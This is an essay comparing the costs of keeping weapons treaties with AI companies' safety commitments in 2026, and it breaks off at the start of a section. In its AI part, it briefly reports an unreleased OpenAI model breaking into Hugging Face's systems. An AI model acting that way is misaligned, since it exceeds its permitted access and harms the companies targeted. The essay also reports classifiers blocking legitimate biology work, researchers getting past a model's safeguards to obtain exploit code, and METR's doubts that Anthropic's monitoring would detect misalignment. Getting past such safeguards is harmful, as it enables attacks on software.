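Israel, Egypt and North Korea have gained no visible military advantage by staying outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. Israel has fought many wars since the treaty opened for signature in 1993, without any confirmed use of chemical weapons. Egypt used gas in Yemen in the 1960s but withdrew in 1967 without defeating its opponents. It says it will not join the convention while Israel stays outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but decades of refusal have not changed Israel's policy.

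North Korea may be the best example of a state that gains from keeping chemical weapons. South Korea's defence ministry has long estimated its stock at between 2,500 and 5,000 tonnes, and American and South Korean forces spend money and training time on protection against it. The need for protection could slow them in a war and may add to deterrence. But North Korea also has nuclear weapons and a great deal of artillery within range of Seoul, so nobody can tell what its chemical weapons add. Its one prominent use of them since the treaty was in 2017, when assassins killed Kim Jong Un's half-brother with the nerve agent VX at Kuala Lumpur airport.

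States that stay out of the Chemical Weapons Convention are at a small disadvantage, because members may not trade certain chemicals with them. Among recent holdouts, Syria benefited most clearly from its stockpile, when it agreed in September 2013 to give up the weapons in exchange for an American decision not to bomb. But the United States had threatened to bomb only because Syria had used them.

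### The bill for destroying the stockpiles

The two states with the biggest stockpiles bore the largest measurable burden of the chemical weapons ban. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes on 27 September 2017. The United States destroyed the last of its roughly 28,000 tonnes on 7 July 2023. Both missed the treaty's final deadline of April 2012.

The American destruction programme cost about $40 billion, or $1.4 million a tonne, though in the mid-1980s the army had expected to spend around $2 billion. Old munitions leaked, and people living near the storage sites objected to incinerators, so the army had to develop other methods at some sites. Estimates of Russia's spending run to several billion dollars, some of it from abroad. The United States put about $1 billion into one Russian destruction plant.

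The treaty accounts for only part of the $40 billion. In 1985, eight years before the treaty opened for signature, Congress ordered the army to destroy the existing stockpile, and the army would have had to deal with the ageing weapons anyway. The spending averaged about $1 billion a year, a tiny share of a military budget that exceeded $800 billion by 2023. The treaty's clearest effect on American finances was to commit the country to finishing the destruction.

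Nothing suggests that the United States has fought worse since giving up its chemical weapons. Its enemies have mostly been insurgents mixed in with civilians, so American commanders would have had little reason to use gas. Russia gave up a far larger arsenal, but Dutch and German intelligence agencies now accuse it of investing heavily in a new chemical weapons programme. If they are right, destroying a declared stockpile does not prevent a state from using smaller quantities later.

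### What the inspectors caught and missed

Inspectors are good at checking what a state has declared. By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents that members had declared since 1997. That included about 1,300 tonnes from Syria, which the Syrian government could otherwise have used in attacks much deadlier than the ones it carried out with chlorine. Preventing such attacks may be the treaty's largest military effect, though nobody can know how many it prevented.

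Inspectors are much worse at finding weapons a state leaves out of its declaration than at checking those it lists. In January 2016 the OPCW confirmed that Syria's declared weapons were gone, but fifteen months later sarin killed people in Khan Shaykhoun. Syria had either hidden some or made more. Declarations could not deal with chlorine at all, since every country needs it to treat water. Russia's declaration was also incomplete, if the British government is right. In March 2018, six months after Russia finished destroying its stockpile, somebody poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in England with Novichok, a nerve agent that Soviet scientists had developed. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it, and Western governments expelled more than 150 Russian diplomats.

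Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection of a suspected site, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years. A search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser, and the suspect would have some time to remove evidence. Governments have preferred to publish intelligence or impose sanctions.

Proving who used a chemical weapon has been harder than proving that one was used. At first the OPCW's investigators in Syria could confirm an attack but were not allowed to name the attacker. The Security Council set up a joint UN-OPCW team with that power in 2015, but Russia vetoed its renewal in November 2017. In June 2018, after the attack on Douma, the treaty's members voted to let the OPCW itself identify attackers in Syria. Its finding on Douma came almost five years after the attack, long after the government had taken the town.

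Ukraine has also been waiting for an investigation. In July 2025 Reuters reported that no member had asked the OPCW for a full investigation in Ukraine, which the organisation cannot start by itself. On 25 November 2026, more than two years after the grenade fell into the trench, officials from 34 countries and the European Union called for the OPCW to identify the perpetrators.

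## When has keeping a treaty been costly?

States that gave up mines, cluster munitions and poison gas have mostly lost little. Five conditions limited the disadvantage: the weapons rarely decided battles, armies had legal substitutes, allies outside the treaties kept the weapons, stigma restrained some states that had not joined, and members could withdraw. None of these conditions held everywhere, and fewer apply to more valuable weapons such as missiles and battleships.

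### Why restraint was usually cheap

Giving up a weapon that adds a few per cent to an army's effectiveness rarely changes the result of a battle, because few battles are that close. Mines and gas have seldom decided a war. They matter more when an army is near its limit, as Ukraine was during the shell shortage of 2023, or when their targets have no protection, like the families in Douma. Governments plan for their worst war, and a weapon's average effect over many wars is a poor guide to its effect in that one.

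The three treaties ban narrow classes of weapon and leave similar weapons legal, so a rich state with long notice can buy replacements, as Finland did. But a replacement may do only some of what the banned weapon did, or be in short supply when allies want it too.

Allies can fill some of these gaps, as American cluster shells might for British and German troops in eastern Europe, but the ally then pays for the weapon and decides when to use it. The United States has no stronger ally to rely on, which may be one reason it found the mine ban harder to accept than Canada did.

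Stigma against a banned weapon helps State parties because they lose less if their opponents also hold back from using it. But stigma works best on governments that care about their reputation, and threatened states seldom fear those governments. It can also make a well-armed ally less useful, since a government embarrassed to own cluster shells will be slower to fire them on a State party's behalf.

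The right to leave a treaty further limits the disadvantage of keeping it, because a state can give up a weapon while it feels safe and take it back when it no longer does. Taking it back is slow, as Finland has found, and a state already at war can't leave the mine or cluster treaty. Exits also strengthen the selection effect, since the most exposed states tend to leave first.

### Russia's banned missile

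The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, both nuclear and conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by June 1991, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. Each could inspect the other's missile sites until 2001.

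Russia began secretly developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* describes how Russia disguised the tests. The treaty allowed countries to test sea- and air-launched missiles from a fixed launcher on land. Russia flew the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Neither test looked illegal by itself, but together they let Russia develop a long-range missile it could fire from a truck. Russia denied this and put the missile's maximum range at under 480 kilometres.

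| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2008 | The United States notices Russian cruise missile tests |
| 2013 | The United States raises its concerns with Russia |
| July 2014 | The United States publicly accuses Russia of a violation |
| December 2016 | Russia deploys the missile, according to press reports |
| August 2019 | The United States leaves the treaty |
| December 2022 | The US Army accepts its first battery of similar range |
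| April 2024 | The US Army sends a battery to the Philippines for an exercise |

The Congressional Research Service gives the last two dates. The United States therefore went about six years without an equivalent to a missile that Russia had deployed, and it was free to build one for more than three of those years.

Keeping the INF Treaty probably did little to weaken the United States against Russia. Jim Mattis, soon to be defence secretary, told senators in early 2017 that Russia's violation gave it no "significant military advantage", although by October 2018 he was calling the situation "untenable". In March 2017 General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress that the United States could meet all its military requirements while complying with the treaty. The treaty never covered missiles launched from ships or aircraft, and the United States had deployed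 Tomahawk cruise missiles of both kinds in the 1980s, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Sends Once-Barred Missiles to Philippines Exercise*.

Russia's later use of the 9M729 in Ukraine gives some evidence of what the missile could do. *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (Reuters, 2025) cited a Ukrainian official who said Russia had fired it 23 times since August 2025 and twice in 2022. A military source said one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. Russia could already reach all of Ukraine with missiles from ships and aircraft. Jeffrey Lewis, a missile specialist at Middlebury College, told Reuters that the 9M729 gave Russia more missiles to fire and let it attack from slightly different directions. Douglas Barrie of the International Institute for Strategic Studies said Russia could also launch it from safer places deep inside its own territory.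 These gains were real but modest, and Ukraine would have faced the missile even if the United States had owned a matching one.

The better argument that the treaty hurt the United States is that it never bound China. According to Fox News' *Adm. Harris*, Admiral Harry Harris, the US commander in the Pacific, told a senator in 2017 that he had no missiles in the banned range. He estimated that 90 per cent of China's land-based missiles fell within it. By 2026 American intelligence counted 1,300 Chinese medium-range missiles and 300 Chinese ground-launched cruise missiles, according to The Washington Times (2026). Montgomery told a congressional commission in *Managing China's Missile Threat* that the United States was losing its military advantage in the western Pacific and that ground-launched missiles might partly make up for the loss.

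Ships and aircraft are weaker substitutes for ground-launched missiles in Asia, because Chinese missiles can threaten both the ships and the airfields. A launcher on a truck is easier to hide. But American launchers need an ally willing to host them, and leaving the treaty did not provide one. The treaty probably weakened the US position in Asia, but there has been no war to show by how much.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington wants to protect the negotiating process and so keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The eleven years between the first suspicious tests and the American exit seem to support this. Some of the delay was reasonable, since American officials needed several tests to establish that the missile was ground-launched. But they were sure enough to accuse Russia in July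 2014, and the United States stayed in the treaty for another five years.

Russia had considered leaving the INF Treaty openly. Its defence minister sounded out Washington about withdrawal in 2005, according to Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died*, and said in 2007 that Russia wanted missiles the treaty banned to counter Iran, Pakistan and China. Cheating suited Russia better than withdrawal because Russia got the missile while the United States remained bound by the treaty.

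### The Soviet germ weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. It has no inspectors. The United States had already ended its offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then greatly expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Soviet scientists prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons.

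In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme from defectors, starting in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) treats the case as evidence that a treaty relying on self-reporting, as the Biological Weapons Convention does, can miss a large violation. A later attempt to add verification to the convention failed when the United States rejected it, partly to protect companies' commercial secrets.

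For about seventeen years, the United States kept a ban that the Soviet Union was breaking. Moscow doesn't seem to have gained anything from breaking it. It could not use the weapons to threaten anyone without admitting it had them, and the United States could answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. The programme took scientists and money from a struggling economy and was still running when the Soviet state collapsed.

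The United States stopped routine smallpox vaccination in 1972, so a Soviet smallpox attack during a major war could have been catastrophic. Vaccines and detectors, which the Biological Weapons Convention allows, would have protected people from smallpox, but American germ weapons would not have. If trusting the treaty harmed Western countries, it was probably by making them prepare their defences less carefully.

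### Battleships after 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. It capped new battleships at 35,000 tons and barred the United States from adding fortifications in the Philippines and Guam. Japan gave notice of withdrawal in December 1934 and was free of the limits at the end of 1936.

The United States went fourteen years without the right to strengthen its most exposed Pacific bases. Under a later agreement, it also held new battleships to 35,000 tons until 1938, as Britain and France did. Japan secretly started building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, in November 1937.

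| | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Battleship tonnage allowed in 1922 | 525,000 | 315,000 |
| Carrier tonnage allowed in 1922 | 135,000 | 81,000 |
| Fleet carriers, December 1941 | 7, of which 3 in the Pacific | 6 |
| New battleships entering service, 1941–1944 | 10 | 2 |

Leaving the naval treaties helped Japan at first. Two of the six carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor were ships it had begun after the limits ended. Japan captured Guam within days and the Philippines within five months. However, the treaties were only part of the reason for American weakness. Congress had not paid for all the ships they allowed, and in 1939, when the United States was free to fortify Guam, the House of Representatives refused $5 million to improve the island's harbour.

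In the longer run, leaving probably hurt Japan more than the treaty had hurt the United States. The limits had held the United States to a lead of five to three, although its economy was far larger than Japan's. Without them, it could build as much as it was willing to pay for, and in 1940 Congress authorised a fleet expansion of about 70 per cent. Japanese planners expected their navy to fall from about 70 per cent of the American one in late 1941 to about 30 per cent by 1944, which gave them a reason to attack early. The *Yamato* fired on enemy ships in only one battle, and American aircraft sank both it and its sister ship.

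### Why treaties on valuable weapons are rare

The naval treaty did not limit armies or air forces, though the same governments discussed limiting both. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) try to explain why states so seldom agree to limit weapons even though arming is so expensive. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, so Coe and Vaynman ask why states don't remove that fear by allowing inspections.

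One argument is that inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. An inspection that proves a base holds no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base. If proving compliance requires very intrusive inspections, the inspecting state may learn so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the agreement.

In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches and offers concessions in return for restraint. In each period, a secret programme succeeds with probability λ. If it doesn't succeed, the watching state detects it with probability τ. Let S be what the two states together save by having a deal, G the cheater's gain from a successful programme compared with being caught and punished, and k what the programme costs in each period. If one ignores the discount on future benefits, cheating doesn't pay when

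[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

The right-hand side is the cheater's expected profit. The left-hand side is the largest reward the watching state can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that the cheater loses it. The cheater loses the reward if the watching state detects the programme, or if the programme succeeds, since a new weapon soon becomes obvious.

Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 20, G is 100 and k is 2. The right-hand side is 8 and the left-hand side is 2 + 18τ, so the watching state must have at least a one-in-three chance of detecting the programme in each period. If the weapon is more valuable and G is 200, the right-hand side rises to 18 and the chance of detection must be at least 89 per cent.

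A state can sometimes detect violations well with its own spies and satellites. Otherwise it needs inspections, and better inspections expose more secrets. If inspections become too dangerous for the inspected state once they can catch 60 per cent of violations, the two states can limit only weapons for which a lower detection rate is enough. In the model, if inspections exposed no secrets other than violations, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

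*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which makes a case for limits on advanced AI, argues that verification has worked best where states can easily tell a weapon from civilian technology. The naval limits fit this well. A battleship took years to build and spies could see it under construction, so nobody needed inspectors. The *Yamato* is a partial exception, since American intelligence knew that Japan was building battleships but underestimated this one's size. Soldiers and aircraft were harder to count because a country could call up civilians and convert its civilian factories. Inspections could have settled the matter, but Britain refused them because they would have exposed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", meaning how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

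Iraq after 1991 is the clearest failure of weapons inspections. The United States wanted to inspect Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that had hidden his weapons programmes and also ran his personal security. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Saddam had given up the weapons by then, but he resisted the inspections, and American officials took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding them.

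The INF negotiations are a useful comparison because the missiles were the same throughout. Between 1980 and 1983 the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen American stealth and radar technology. After 1985 the two sides settled on narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type without revealing the design of the legal ones. They signed the treaty in 1987.

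Coe and Vaynman say that the three arms races they examine account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the spending the inspection problem caused. Governments may also not want a deal in the first place, as Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out. Vaynman has since studied domestic politics. In her 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, she argues that uncertainty after events such as a change of leader can make agreements possible, according to the New Books Network's page on the book.

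States signed the Biological Weapons Convention with almost no means of checking compliance. In the model, a deal exists only if neither side arms, and the Soviet Union went on arming, so the convention doesn't contradict the theory. The United States could sign because it had already given up germ weapons and didn't depend on Soviet honesty. Weak checks are similarly acceptable for the mine and cluster munition bans because most members lose little if another state cheats.

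The model also has only two states, so it leaves out states that stay outside a treaty. Even if Russia had kept the INF Treaty, the United States might still have found it costly because it did not bind China.

### When both sides could check

Nuclear weapons are the most valuable weapons that states have limited, yet keeping the limits doesn't seem to have put the United States or the Soviet Union at a serious disadvantage. Their negotiators failed to agree on a freeze in 1964. They succeeded in 1972 with the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement, after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) added short-notice inspections of suspicious sites and permanent monitoring of certain facilities. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* credits this series of treaties with stabilising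 the competition and making it more predictable.

Some of these limits were easy to keep, as Downs and colleagues pointed out about the 1972 agreement. Governments also use treaties to gain an advantage, as Maurer (2018) argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, a study of Nixon's negotiation of the 1972 treaty on missile defences. A state that persuades a rival to limit weapons in which the rival is ahead may gain more from keeping the treaty than it gives up.

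The United States and Russia extended New START, the last treaty in the series, for five years in February 2021, according to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February. Wasil and colleagues note that both countries said they would stay within the numerical limits, though neither could verify the other's compliance as well as before. The treaty expired in February 2026.

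A limit is also safer to keep than a total ban. Coe and Vaynman observe that a state allowed a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a state allowed none, because a few hidden weapons would change the balance much less. New START let each side deploy 1,550 warheads, so a small violation would not have left the other defenceless. Both sides also kept spare warheads that they could load onto missiles if the treaty collapsed. The United States had no such reserve under the INF Treaty, which banned a whole class of missile, and the Army did not get its first battery until more than three years after the United States withdrew.

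## Have AI companies lost ground by keeping safety commitments?

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems have made safety commitments, which are public promises to limit, test or delay a system for safety reasons. A company may give up time, money, computing power or sales to keep these promises, while its rivals may ignore the same limits.

The evidence for AI is better than for weapons in one respect, because a company can run the same test on an AI model with and without its safeguards, while an army cannot fight the same war twice. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has published several such comparisons, though it has an interest in showing that its safeguards cause little trouble.

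### What safeguards cost to run

Anthropic's main defence against misuse is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and stop the main model from answering dangerous requests. They also guard against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. When Anthropic tested its first version, 86 per cent of advanced jailbreak attempts worked on the unguarded model and 4.4 per cent on the guarded one. Refusals to ordinary users did not rise by a statistically significant amount, but running the model took about 24 per cent more computing power.

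The next version of Anthropic's classifiers adds only about 1 per cent to computing needs, according to the company. A lightweight probe screens every exchange using the main model's internal activity, and only suspicious exchanges go to a more powerful classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, or one request in 2,000, in tests on real traffic. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the rate of wrongful refusals would be lower.

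Anthropic had long used classifiers to block only a narrow selection of requests, mainly about biological weapons, and a company could easily do that without losing much ground. But its newest models are good enough at hacking and biology that it decided to block far more.

### One model, sold in two forms

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for everybody and had broad safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and was for a small group of approved organisations that defend computer systems. When Fable's classifiers flag a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older Claude model answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. The company acknowledged that the classifiers, as it had set them, also catch some harmless requests.

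Most of the burden fell on people with legitimate work in those fields. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic said in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. By August it had cut biology interruptions by about 85 per cent, but Fable still was not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

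The third version came out on 9 November, again as one model in two forms at the same price. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent on a test of scientific computing tasks and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3. The company attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened, but the margin of error is about four points for each model, so the true difference could be zero. The gap had been wider on a coding test in September, when Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

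Independent testers put Fable at or near the top even with its safeguards on. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, ranked Fable 5.2 first when run at its highest setting (*Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, 2026). Epoch AI, a research group, graded models by hand on work from its own staff and scored Fable 17 points above OpenAI's best model (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). The two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

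These rankings show that Anthropic can keep its safeguards and still lead, though Fable might have led by more without them. Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, has safeguards too. It also uses a classifier to spot biology questions, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares Mythos with a separate OpenAI model for cybersecurity. If the leading companies restrict the same subjects, none of them loses many customers to the others by doing so.

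The average scores also hide how much the worst-affected customers lose, just as the average for treaty members hides the losses of the few states that needed the weapon. For two hacking tests and one protein design test, Anthropic published the scores of Mythos 5.2 but not of Fable 5.2. A security specialist who pays for Fable 5.2 and triggers its safeguards gets an answer from Opus 4.8, a model from before June. Approved specialists can apply for Mythos. Nobody seems to have published how many of the others took their work to another company.

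Delay probably set Anthropic back more than the computing it spent on safety. It finished a first Mythos model by April 2026 and released it only to selected defenders of critical software, so general customers waited about two months for anything comparable. Anthropic gave safety as the reason, but it was also short of computing capacity and might have had to ration the model in April anyway. At the June launch, it planned to take Fable 5 out of its subscriptions after two weeks because it could not predict demand.

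### Nineteen days offline

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

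Anthropic then found that weaker models, including one from OpenAI and one from China, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

Losing the model for nineteen days was a bigger interruption than getting a weaker answer in one session out of twenty. A company can therefore lose sales because its safeguards look too weak or because they are too strict. The penalized company had also just doubled its staff working on these safeguards, while the makers of the other models apparently kept selling theirs.

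### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, matched levels of AI capability to the safeguards each would need. In its boldest commitment, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as the research organisation GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped that promise. The new policy took effect the day the company announced it, whereas a state leaving the mine ban must give six months' notice. The company argued in its announcement that if one developer paused and others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective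 regulation, according to Firstpost. An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

The model releases later that year give an idea of how far Anthropic would have fallen behind if it had paused in June 2026, after Fable 5, and OpenAI had not. The table compares Fable 5 with its November successor and with GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model in Anthropic's November comparison.

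| Test | Fable 5 (June) | Fable 5.2 (November) | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific computing (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 24.7% | 74.6% | 68.1% |
| Business tasks (AutomationBench) | 17.1% | 51.4% | 41.4% |
| Expert knowledge (Humanity's Last Exam, with tools) | 63.8% | 74.2% | 57.2% |

In September's comparison, Fable 5 scored 24.7 per cent on the scientific test, slightly ahead of OpenAI's model at 22.4. Two months later it would have been 43 points behind. It would have trailed by 24 points on the business test, partly because it scored zero on tasks the safeguards interrupted, but it would still have led on the knowledge test. By pausing alone for five months, Anthropic could thus have lost its lead in some of the work that customers pay for.

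That supports the commercial half of Anthropic's argument. The other half, that the world would be less safe if Anthropic fell behind, depends on how much Anthropic influences rivals and governments by being at the front. Nobody has measured that, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in the answer.

Nothing suggests that Anthropic ever paused under the old policy, so no one could measure how much the promise to pause set it back. Similarly, Finland left the mine ban treaty before it had to fight a war without mines. The policy may still have put Anthropic at some disadvantage by pushing it to build safeguards early. Anthropic also showed some restraint after giving up the promise, holding back the first Mythos model about six weeks later.

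Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. *TIME* reported that the company would still delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic judges for itself whether these conditions hold.

The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers saw the February decision as a broken promise, and that some now thought no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accused the company of warning against self-improving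 AI while racing to build it first, and its organisers also cited the February decision. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably did not all object to the same thing. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

### How much the remaining commitments demand

Anthropic replaced the pause with promises to publish reports on the risks of its models and to have outsiders review them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined one such report in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against human intentions was low.

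METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave well. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

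This matters for the cost figures because a weak safeguard is usually cheaper than a strong one, just as a shallow treaty is easier to keep than a deep one. The 1 per cent in extra computing covers blocking dangerous requests from users, but not making sure that a more capable model would not cause harm by itself. If METR is right, Anthropic has not yet done enough of that second kind of work for anyone to know what it would cost.

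### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI has never had to abandon a promise in the same way, because it wrote an escape clause into its policy. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, the company must have safeguards in place while it is still developing the model.

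The clause lets OpenAI adjust these requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and judge that its adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and sought comment from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI.

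OpenAI's condition about overall risk is weak because, once a rival has released a model without safeguards, a second such model may add little danger, and almost any adjustment could pass. Keeping safeguards above the rival's is also easy if the rival has none. The duty to announce the change is probably a stronger restraint, since OpenAI would have to tell customers and regulators that it was lowering its standards. It does not appear to have done so, and the clause, like Anthropic's pause, has therefore produced no evidence on whether safety commitments make companies lose ground.

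In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. In August the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had concluded that another, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

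### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute over military use is the clearest case of a company being harmed because it refused to drop a limit. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It wanted assurances that the military would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes.

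| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Anthropic signs the contract |
| Late February 2026 | Talks fail, and the Pentagon moves to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| 27 August 2026 | A federal judge in San Francisco strikes down one designation |
| 25 September 2026 | An appeals court in Washington upholds the other by two votes to one |

The label restricts the military's use of Claude and defence contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. The Pentagon issued it under two legal provisions, so Anthropic sued in two courts. According to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, the San Francisco judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the label "unlawful retaliation". The appeals court, ruling on the other provision, decided that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider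 it a security risk to keep Claude in its systems.

The surviving designation is enough to restrict Claude in Pentagon work despite the other ruling. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported that the company was weighing its options. The panel delayed the effect of its decision, and Anthropic could still seek further review.

The lost contract's full value of $200 million is about 1.2 per cent of what Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026. The restrictions on contractors could matter more, because a firm that has to use another system for its military work may stop using Claude for its civilian work too. No published figure shows the size of those losses.

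OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within days of the breakdown. Because the military could replace Anthropic quickly, Anthropic lost a customer over its limits without necessarily changing what the military can do with AI, as critics of unilateral restraint predict. However, the penalty came from Anthropic's own government, not from a competitor. Without the designation, Anthropic would have lost one contract but kept its business with contractors.

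Within a few days in February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause but refused to drop its limits on military use. Pausing could have made it lose its place among the leading companies. Keeping the military limits put a known contract at risk, though Anthropic may not have expected the government to go as far as it did.

### Revenue of $17 billion a quarter

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the Pentagon dispute began. Growth then slowed to 47 per cent, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

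Anthropic's twelvefold rise in revenue does not show that its safety commitments cost it nothing, because growth that large could hide a modest loss of sales. Suppose that the safeguards, the delays and the Pentagon's restrictions together reduced sales by 5 per cent. Without them, Anthropic would have earned about $17.9 billion in the quarter, and its revenue would have grown 12.8 times instead of 12.1. Nobody could detect that difference in the company's accounts, but $900 million a quarter would pay for a great deal of safety research.

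The commitment that might have been the greatest burden also never took effect. Companies, like states, tend to make the promises that burden them least, and they can revise the others before having to act on them. Anthropic's results therefore show what happened to a company that kept fairly cheap safeguards and accepted one expensive dispute, but not what would have happened to a company that stopped for five months.

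Some of the growth may even have come from restraint. Banks, hospitals and governments might prefer a supplier with a reputation for caution, and Anthropic may have won contracts that a more reckless company would have lost. If so, a company could have a commercial reason to keep its safety commitments whatever its rivals did. But the reputation would be worth less if every company had it, and it could suffer when a company publicly revises its promises. Nobody appears to have measured how many of Anthropic's customers chose it for its safety record and how many just wanted the best model.

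## What does the weapons record imply for partial AI agreements?

No leading AI company is known to have paused development while its rivals continued, so nobody can measure how much ground a company would lose by making this most demanding kind of safety commitment. The weapons treaties offer indirect evidence. States lost little by keeping the treaties when the banned weapons seldom decided battles, legal substitutes existed, allies kept the weapons, stigma restrained states that hadn't joined, and members could leave. An agreement among only some companies or countries to limit advanced AI would meet fewer of these conditions than the mine ban did.

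### The five conditions

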